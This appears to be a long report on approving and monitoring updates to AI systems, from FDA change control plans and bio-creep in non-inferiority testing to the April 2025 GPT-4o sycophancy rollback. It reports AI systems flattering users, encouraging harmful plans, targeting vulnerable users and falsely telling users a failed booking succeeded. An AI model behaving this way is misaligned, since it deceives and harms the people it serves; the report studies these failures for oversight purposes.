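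*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices authorized through November 2024 with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. These early recalls suggest that many of the faults were present from the start. If so, a plan for later changes would not have prevented them.

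It is too early to compare recalls in devices with and without plans. About 6% of the 950 devices had a recall. At that rate, we would expect about three recalls among the 43 devices with plans that Dabek and colleagues identified, and fewer in practice because most of them are new. If plans halved the risk, the difference would be one or two recalls, which could easily be chance. Makers also choose whether to have a plan, and those that do may be more careful anyway.

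Adverse event reports are even less informative. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and hospitals and patients can report problems too. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that 108 possibly involved the AI and that 148 contained too little information to tell. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the same reporting system for AI devices authorized from 2010 to 2023 and concluded that it was inadequate for judging their safety. The system depends on someone noticing that a device malfunctioned. If a model's sensitivity falls from 95% to 90%, each missed case looks like an ordinary miss, so nobody has an event to report.

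### Clinical models can get worse without an update

The best evidence of decline comes from clinical prediction models outside the FDA's list. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, trained seven kinds of model on one year of admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on the following nine years. The models remained about as good at ranking patients from low to high risk, but the risks they predicted were increasingly too high. Checking only the ranking would have missed this problem, and a hospital that acted whenever the predicted risk passed a fixed threshold would have treated more and more patients unnecessarily.

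Change can also be sudden. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that daily alerts from a widely used sepsis model rose by 43% when the pandemic arrived, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Some of the increase may have been appropriate, because the remaining patients were sicker. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy, but staff had to deal with the additional alerts whether or not they were accurate.

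In both cases the software stayed the same while the patients or the hospitals changed. A PCCP's acceptance tests run when the maker prepares an update. If the maker leaves the model alone, only the plan's monitoring can detect a decline, and there is little agreement on how to monitor.

On September 30, 2025, nine months after issuing its final guidance on predetermined change control plans, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures people use, where the data come from, what should trigger a closer look and how users' behavior affects the results. It was most interested in methods already working in clinics. Comments closed on December 1, and the request imposed no duties on device makers.

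In the same month, *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) proposed concentrating monitoring on AI devices whose output is unpredictable and whose mistakes could seriously harm patients, and leaving the rest to the FDA's existing safety processes. This would save effort, but someone would have to decide in advance which devices are predictable, and the kidney models would probably have looked predictable in their first year.

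### The burdens regulators expect

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) also lists practical difficulties with plans. Makers need more time to prepare a submission that includes a plan, which raises their initial costs and can delay the product. The IMDRF suggests that a maker worried about delay could leave the plan out of its first submission and add it when it first files for a change. Reviewers also have more to assess, and they are still learning how to judge newer proposals, such as changes specific to one hospital.

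Plans are also harder to use internationally. Countries differ on which changes need a submission, and therefore on what belongs in a plan. A manufacturer selling in several countries may need several versions of the same plan, or one country may accept an update that another still wants to review. Regulators that rely on each other's decisions will have to work out what to do when one of those decisions also permits future changes.

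Traceability may be the most demanding item on the list. The IMDRF observes that plans spread risk across a product's life, so makers and regulators need to trace each change from its authorized description to the test that justified it and the version that reached users. Its N90 document suggests linking every planned change to its own test from the start. Without such records, a maker could not monitor the cumulative effect of its changes, which the IMDRF also asks makers to do.

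## Can a series of approved updates add up to a large decline?

An update can pass a non-inferiority test and still be slightly worse than the version it replaces, because the test allows any decline smaller than the margin. One such update does little harm, but a company that releases dozens of them can end up with a much worse product without failing a test. The size of the possible decline depends mainly on which earlier version the company compares each update with and how many updates it tests.

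### Testing that a new version is not much worse

Non-inferiority tests come from drug trials. A new drug may have useful advantages over the standard one, but its developers still need to show that it is not unacceptably worse at treating the disease (Fleming, 2007). An ordinary trial that finds no significant difference does not show this, because it may have been too small to detect one.

A non-inferiority trial reverses the burden of proof. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) uses C for the effect of the standard drug, T for the effect of the new one and M for the margin. The starting hypothesis is that the new drug is worse by at least the margin (C − T ≥ M), and the maker needs evidence to reject it. The maker calculates a 95% confidence interval for C − T, and the drug passes if the top of the interval is below M. A drug that is worse by exactly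 M has a 2.5% chance of passing. Small trials usually fail because their intervals are wide.

China's device regulator uses a different test. It treats retraining on new data as a major change if performance differs significantly from that at the last registration, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Every update therefore has the same baseline until the next registration. But a maker that tests on very few cases will rarely find a significant difference, so it can more easily avoid review.

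For an AI assistant, suppose the original version endorses bad plans in 10% of test conversations and the margin is 2 percentage points. The number of conversations needed per version is approximately:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / M²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two versions' rates. Setting z_α to 1.96 gives the one-sided 2.5% error rate, and setting z_β to 1.28 gives an unchanged version a 90% chance of passing (90% power). With both rates at 10%, the formula gives 10.5 × 0.18 / 0.0004, or about 4,700 graded conversations per version. A 1-point margin would require about 19,000. To apply the 2-point limit separately to teenagers, the company would need about 4,700 conversations typical of teenagers.

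These conversations must be independent. Suppose a company writes 47 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times. If a tenth of the variation in results comes from differences between scenarios, the 4,700 conversations carry about as much information as 430 independent ones.

A non-inferiority test is also easier to pass when it is run carelessly. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants in a drug trial switch to the other treatment, the chance of a false pass can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%, because switching makes the two groups more alike. Poor grading would similarly make two versions of an assistant look more alike. If a grader misses half of the bad endorsements, a rise in their rate from 10% to 13% looks like a rise from 5% to 6.5%, which is within the margin.

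### Small losses add up

If the company compares each new version only with the last one and allows a 2-point margin, ten updates could raise the rate of bad endorsements from 10% to almost 30%, even if every test result is correct. Statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep.

A loss of 20 points is the upper limit, and a slower decline is more likely. An update that loses nearly 2 points will usually fail a test with 4,700 conversations per version. But an update that loses half a point passes about two times in three, and after nine such updates, a tenth would still have a better than even chance of passing. Ten of them would raise the rate from 10% to 15%. If one failed, the company could alter it slightly and try again.

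With a frozen baseline, the company compares every version with the original. A version with one half-point loss would pass two times in three. A second such loss would leave the assistant a full point worse than the original, and that version would pass about one time in three. A fourth would bring the total loss to 2 points and the rate to 12%, and the chance of passing would be 2.5%. As long as the test results are correct, the true loss stays below 2 points, however many updates there are.

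The FDA applies the same idea when it requires competitors to compare their products with the version of a device that the FDA first cleared. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing margins partly on the comparison drug's original placebo-controlled trials, so that losses do not build up from one drug to the next.

A frozen baseline can hold later versions only to the standard that the original version met. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that a non-inferiority test makes sense only if good evidence supports the treatment used as the standard. If an assistant already flatters its users when the company freezes the baseline, later versions can flatter them just as much and pass.

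### Six ways to approve updates

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) uses simulations to study bio-creep under the FDA's 2019 proposal. In the model, a developer proposes a new version at each time step, and an automatic policy uses data collected after the proposal to decide whether to approve it. The developer may propose any version, including worse ones.

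They define an acceptable update as one that is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. If m_k(f) is the score of version f on measure k, and ε_k is the margin for that measure, an update from f to f′ is acceptable when:

- m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε_k for every k, and
- m_k(f′) > m_k(f) for at least one k.

The simulated device had two measures, sensitivity and specificity, each with a margin of 5 percentage points. Feng and colleagues compared six policies:

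- **Fixed** never approves an update.
- **Blind** approves every update.
- **Reset** tests each update against the latest approved version.
- **Baseline** tests each update against the original.
- **BAC** (bad approval count) tests each update against every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, and limits the expected number of bad approvals in a recent window of time. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version.
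- **BABR** (bad approval and benchmark ratios) works similarly but allows more risk after proven improvements. It limits the number of bad approvals relative to the number of "benchmarks", which are approved versions that have proved better than the previous benchmark.

BABR counts benchmarks because a developer could inflate a count of approvals by alternating between two similar versions. In the simulations, the BAC limit was 0.2 expected bad approvals in a 15-step window.

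The table gives results for sensitivity from three of the simulations, averaged over 50 runs. Specificity followed almost the same pattern.

| Policy | Final sensitivity when proposals slowly get worse | Final sensitivity when proposals improve, then alternately worsen and improve | Average sensitivity over time when proposals improve greatly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Blind | No better than chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
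| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

In the first simulation, each proposal made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the developer alternated which measure got worse. Each change looked like a reasonable trade, but about nine of them passed under Reset, and both measures fell by about 7 points. The loss under Baseline was about 1 point.

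The second simulation exposed a weakness in the frozen baseline. The proposals improved at first, so later versions were much better than the original. Baseline then approved versions that gave up part of this gain, because they still compared well with the original. It finished at 74.9%, while Reset finished at 80.1%.

The FDA recommends comparing each version with both the original and the most recent one, but later improvements could still be lost gradually under that rule. A plan would prevent this by comparing each version with the original and with the best proven version so far.

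The stricter policies delay good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, all the policies except Fixed ended at about 80%. But BAC took longer to get there, and averaged 75.3% along the way, compared with 79.0% for Blind. Patients examined in the meantime got the less accurate version.

Feng and colleagues concluded that no automatic policy of this kind could control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggested that human experts do a full analysis every couple of years and an automatic policy handle updates in between. For an assistant, this would mean scheduling some re-reviews by date, even if every update had stayed within the plan.

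### Repeated testing lets bad updates through

A frozen baseline limits the total decline only when the tests are right, and a company that tests often enough will eventually get a wrong result. If each unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 such updates passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With the 2.5% error rate used in drug trials, the chance is about 40%. Cursor can produce a new version of its coding assistant every five hours, so 20 updates would take about four days.

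These figures assume new test data for every update. Reusing data creates another problem, because developers learn from each result. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tried 50 changes, all of which made the model worse, on one set of 100 test cases and learned only whether each had passed. With a 10% error rate for each test and no correction for repetition, the developer had a 75% chance of getting at least one change approved. By the end, the test showed that the model's AUC (a score for ranking cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

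False improvements are also common when the developer, unlike this simulated one, is not trying to exploit the test. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined five collections of prediction tasks, using a rule that accepted any update that scored higher than the old model on the data used to choose it. On separate data, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates only matched the old model or did worse. That share was 38% to 64% among updates that had gained half a point or less, and at most 4% among those that had gained more than 2 points.

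A company therefore needs new test conversations for each update, or a correction for reusing the old ones. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) follows common software practice in proposing a frozen set of tests, including past failures, that developers rerun whenever the model, prompt or underlying documents change. These tests help catch known faults that return, but developers will gradually tune their product to them. A change control plan for an assistant could freeze the original version and test both it and the updated version on new conversations each time.

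### Spreading an error budget over many updates

An error budget limits the chance of ever approving a bad update. If a company plans 20 updates and will accept a 2.5% risk over all of them, it can test each one at 0.125%. The total risk is then at most 2.5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

If nobody knows how many updates there will be, the company can give each update a smaller share of the total budget than the one before. With a total budget of δ, update number r gets 6δ/(π²r²), so the shares never add up to more than δ, however many updates there are. For a budget of 2.5%, the first update gets about 1.5% and the twentieth about 0.004%.

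This requires the company to run larger tests or reject more updates. In the earlier example, testing each of 20 updates at 0.125% raises the requirement from 4,700 conversations per version to about 8,300. If the company stays at 4,700, the chance that an unchanged version passes falls from 90% to about 59%, so the company would wrongly reject about four in ten harmless updates. With the shrinking shares, the twentieth update would need about 12,300 conversations per version.

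Planning the updates in advance can recover some of the lost approvals. In the 2022 study, Feng and colleagues had developers specify how they would produce future versions, including the data and the training method. If developers can change course after every result, 15 tests could involve any of 32,767 comparisons, and a simple correction has to allow for all of them. If they stay close to a plan, the correction can be much smaller. When most of the 15 proposals were improvements, an average of 2 were approved under the simple correction and 5.5 under the method based on a plan. Both methods kept the overall error rate at 10%. This is a statistical reason to prefer a plan with specific changes over general permission to update.

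Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, combined an error budget with a fixed reference. They studied two AI systems that analyze data. One decides whether two drug products are equivalent, and the other decides whether to launch a new product feature. Another AI model proposed an update in each of ten rounds. The false positive rate was supposed to stay at or below 5%. Without validation, it reached 9.8% for the drug system and 18.3% for the product system. With validation on newly simulated data, it never exceeded 4.5%, and the systems kept 82% and 96%, respectively, of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have given them.

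Sun and colleagues suggest using their method under PCCPs. The method depends on simulating cases in which the right answer is known. That is feasible for a drug comparison but would be much harder for the would-be café owner's question about whether to quit a job.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) also spreads one budget over a series of updates, and it reduces the grading needed. If two versions give the same answer, neither can be more accurate on that question, so only the disagreements need grading. In tests on real pairs of models, this reduced the median number of graded cases from 2,906 to 327. But the guarantee doesn't cover open-ended chat that a judge has to grade, and two versions of an assistant rarely produce identical text.

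The error budget rules out only declines caused by wrong test results, although Balachandran writes that it rules out bio-creep. The method compares each version with the one currently in use, so ten correct approvals, each with a 2-point tolerance, could still add up to a loss of almost 20 points. A company therefore needs a frozen baseline as well as an error budget.

### Rare harms need very large tests

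Some harms are too rare for a comparison of rates to be practical. Suppose a company wants to show that its assistant tells users to stop taking prescribed medication in fewer than 1 in 10,000 relevant conversations. If it tests n conversations and finds no such case, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, because a rate of 3/n would produce no cases only about 5% of the time. By this "rule of three", the company needs about 30,000 conversations without a case.

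A good assistant can easily fail this test. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing no cases in 30,000 conversations. One case would not prove that the assistant was over the limit, but the company would then need about 47,000 conversations in total, with no further cases, to show that the assistant was under the limit. A plan should specify in advance whether the company may extend the test, because otherwise the company could keep testing until it got a favorable result.

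### The baseline gets older

People may bring new kinds of problems to an assistant, and a frozen baseline from two years ago may handle them badly. A new version could then be non-inferior to that baseline and still serve people poorly.

Feng and colleagues tested a case where conditions changed so much that the ranking of versions kept changing too. The proposed updates were worse on average but looked better at certain times. BAC approved some of them and ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% if it had never approved an update.

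A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), proposed a policy that becomes more cautious when performance often drops. The policy can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. This keeps the average loss close to that penalty or below it, provided conditions do not shift too abruptly. The policy needs correct answers for a sample of recent cases at every step. A hospital can often supply these within days, but an AI assistant's users may not know for a year whether its advice was good.

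Some systems change continuously, so there is no separate release to test. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes an alarm for models that adjust themselves to incoming data. It tracks the estimated error across the whole series of versions, limits false alarms, and uses the model's own uncertainty in place of correct answers. The alarm might miss sycophancy, since an assistant can be confident while flattering the user. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that continuous updates can follow random fluctuations and reduce accuracy without anyone noticing, and argues for formal statistical tests of deployed clinical models.

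Test conversations also need updating, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. In an example from *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 only because the new test set is easier. Running the old and new versions on the same new data would show no improvement. The paper also recommends testing each version on older data to check whether it has kept its earlier abilities.

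Companies often use another AI model to grade the conversations, and that model changes too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) studied five updates to AI models that graded essays and found that some made the grading stricter and the rest made it more lenient. A stricter grader could make a harmless update look bad, and a more lenient one could hide a decline. The same grader should therefore score both versions' answers each time. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no validation thresholds for AI judges.

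### Adding measures, and missing others

A plan with more behavioral limits protects users against more kinds of harm but rejects more harmless updates. If an unchanged version has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 35% chance of passing them all. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 90% would take about 8,200 conversations per version for each test, up from 4,700. A bad update is no more likely to get through when it must pass every test, because it still has to pass the test for whatever it made worse.

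The opposite error can occur if a company only has to show an improvement on one measure of its choice. If nothing has improved, ten independent measures with a 5% error rate on each have a 40% chance of producing at least one apparent improvement. A plan should therefore name in advance the measure that an update has to improve.

Averages can also hide harm to particular users. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updates to language models can raise average accuracy while making some answers worse, and that no single signal reliably predicted which ones. An update might make an assistant less sycophantic about business plans but more sycophantic about risky diets, with no change in its overall rate of sycophancy.

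None of these methods can detect a decline in something that nobody measures. An assistant could pass every test of single conversations while discouraging a lonely user from seeing friends over several months. The company would need a way to measure that effect before it could set a margin, and whether anyone can measure user welfare well enough is a separate question.

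## Do updates to assistants trade user welfare for engagement?

At least one update has traded user welfare for engagement. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that brought users back more often in tests. But it flattered them so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and journalists later described the internal decision. Researchers know much less about whether smaller updates make the same trade unnoticed.

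### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness during the model's first year in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff often test many small changes to the training process separately and then combine them into one new version. The training ends with reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to write answers that score highly on reward signals. These signals cover things such as whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

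The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not quantify each change's contribution.

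The new version then went through the usual checks. It generally did well on offline tests, including tests of behavior. These tests score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In the A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI also has expert testers talk with each model before release. Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the behavior "felt" slightly off, but by OpenAI's account nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

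None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, included an instruction not to flatter users, and Fortune pointed out at the time that the new personality directly conflicted with it. The figures were good, but a few experts were uneasy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

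OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. On Sunday night OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

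### The version OpenAI went back to

The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The article reports that engineers had made many candidates for the April update and A/B tested the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users of the winning version, which staff called HH, were more likely to come back every day. By then, the return rate had become an important measure inside the company.

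The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up an internal chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, unless the company didn't count the discussion as testing.

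The rollback also left much of the problem in place. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

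Users complained about HH right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. GG had been in use for about a month by then without a comparable outcry, despite some warning signs. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, but OpenAI did not withdraw the model. GG would therefore have been a poor frozen baseline.

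Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. These cases show how serious the harm could be, but they can't show how much of it the updates caused, because with hundreds of millions of users, some people would have had a crisis while using any version.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

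OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to expert testers, try some versions on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. Sycophancy testing was feasible, because Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. But OpenAI didn't set a pass mark for sycophancy in either of its accounts, and it remained the only judge of whether it had kept its promises.

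GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

Altman later called for "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Futurism took this to mean increasing engagement even if sycophancy increased too, although a company can also use such signals to find answers that failed. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a blog post by ziyunli, quotes the Journal as reporting that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of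 answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on this training improved little on internal tests of subjects such as science and reasoning. Users therefore probably didn't like GPT-4o because it gave better answers in those subjects, though it may have explained things more clearly or been better company.

OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported protests from users who were attached to it.

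### Experiments on training for approval

The April update changed several things at once, so it can't show by itself that training on users' approval causes harm. Two experiments with simulated people tested this more directly.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The interactions began from about 128,000 situations of four kinds: therapy-like conversations, bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

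Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In the therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted approval for them. When its booking tool failed, it learned to tell users the booking had gone through. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down when the model reported it.

In a second version of the therapy test, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The vulnerable users' profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them when the researchers removed those descriptions.

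Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the retrained model scored no worse than the original, so a behavioral limit based on those tests would have allowed the update. Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even though it improved the test scores. They also had another model screen out harmful conversations before training. That stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

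The experiment shows what training on approval can do when some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do so. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup were unrealistic. The harmful behavior also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one over three times the size of the original model.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, one each from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, with instructions to stay truthful. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between pairs of texts, and El and Zou trained each model on the winning texts. In the method shown here, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. They then used another model, GPT-4o, to check how many texts were harmful.

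| Harm | Qwen, before and after training | Llama, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

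Nine of the ten rates rose. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell even though the posts became more popular. Some of the increases were tiny. Llama, for example, wrote about three more misleading sales pitches across the 1,024 products. Qwen's social media posts changed the most, with the trained version winning 57.5% of contests against the original and producing nearly three times as much disinformation. The paper's summary pairs some gains with harms from differently trained models, so the table is a better guide than the summary.

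El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions from the original and trained Llama models. People preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, so the simulated audience predicted real preferences reasonably well, at least for selling electronics. Giving advice is a different task, and the experiment doesn't show how far its results apply to assistants that do it.

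### Do people prefer advice that serves them worse?

Training on approval harms users only if they sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a personal dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot.

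In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to the critical one. They were also 10% less willing to make amends, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsement.

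People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. A company comparing the two chatbots in an A/B test would probably have chosen the sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues had matched that chatbot's rate of endorsement to that of leading commercial systems, so it was not unusually flattering.

The results call for caution because the experiments compared endorsement only with criticism. They left out neutral replies because participants tended to read them as approval. They also measured intentions after a single exchange, so they can't show whether people actually came back or damaged their relationships. Some participants in the live study may have been right about their conflict, in which case an apology wasn't necessarily better.

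Ratings from real users support the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude for the potential to disempower users, meaning to lead them toward false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious distortion of the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

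Ratings were well below average when users said they regretted sending a message Claude had written for them. But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because those users didn't know it was false. A company can therefore use thumbs-up ratings to detect some harms, but not those that users fail to recognize.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people will prefer and used to score answers during training. They had it pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Its picks were about as disempowering as the replies as a whole, so it didn't reliably protect against disempowerment. Anthropic had trained the program to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may explain why its scores lacked the bias found in users' ratings.

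The strongest contrary evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger or what to forecast for the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and the rest talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

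The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them. But on average it moved people away from those leanings and narrowed the gap between opposing groups by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a correct answer, it made people slightly more accurate. The useful information in its replies apparently outweighed the sycophancy. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

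Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, but they compared a typical amount of flattery with open disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical amount with more. People may like some validation but dislike a lot of it. They may also want it more in a quarrel with a friend than in a decision about investments. If so, a company that optimized for engagement would avoid absurd flattery but might still settle on an amount that makes people less likely to apologize.

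In joint research with OpenAI, the MIT Media Lab found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes. The lab described this as a correlation, which does not prove that heavy use causes harm. People who are already lonely or unwell may use ChatGPT more.

### Evidence for slow drift

HH was a sudden fault, and users exposed it within days. A slow decline would be harder to see because each version would feel much like the last. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who compare answers from different releases of ChatGPT to see whether its sycophancy has changed. But they can only compare versions they remember or have saved, and they are unlikely to notice a change of a few percent.

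There is almost no direct evidence that slow drift toward engagement harms users. No published study appears to have run a direct test, which would measure the welfare of people using successive versions of one assistant and compare each version with a fixed earlier one. Meta's report on its chat characters, for example, tracked engagement rather than welfare.

The GPT-4o case comes fairly close. If Altman was right about the last couple of updates, sycophancy had already grown before HH, and users had put up with it. But his remark covers only two updates at one company and isn't backed by published measurements.

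Sharma and colleagues cover the longest period. They examined more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift toward riskier topics explains only part of the rise, because the share also rose within those topics.

The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it built up over several months instead of jumping on the release date, so the new models alone probably don't account for it. Users may have become more willing to talk about personal problems. Or, as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may have rated conversations to complain about them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which explanation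 was right.

Drift can also be in users' favor. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analyzed four weeks of repeated conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and found that its responses changed steadily, although users' states of mind did not detectably change. When users were in distress, the estimated chance that the model would set a boundary, push back or refer them elsewhere rose by about 4 percentage points a week.

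Newer models also tend to do better than GPT-4o. Kirgis and colleagues tested models in ChatGPT's own interface and found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more, though it still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but that it could not detect harmful patterns over long conversations.

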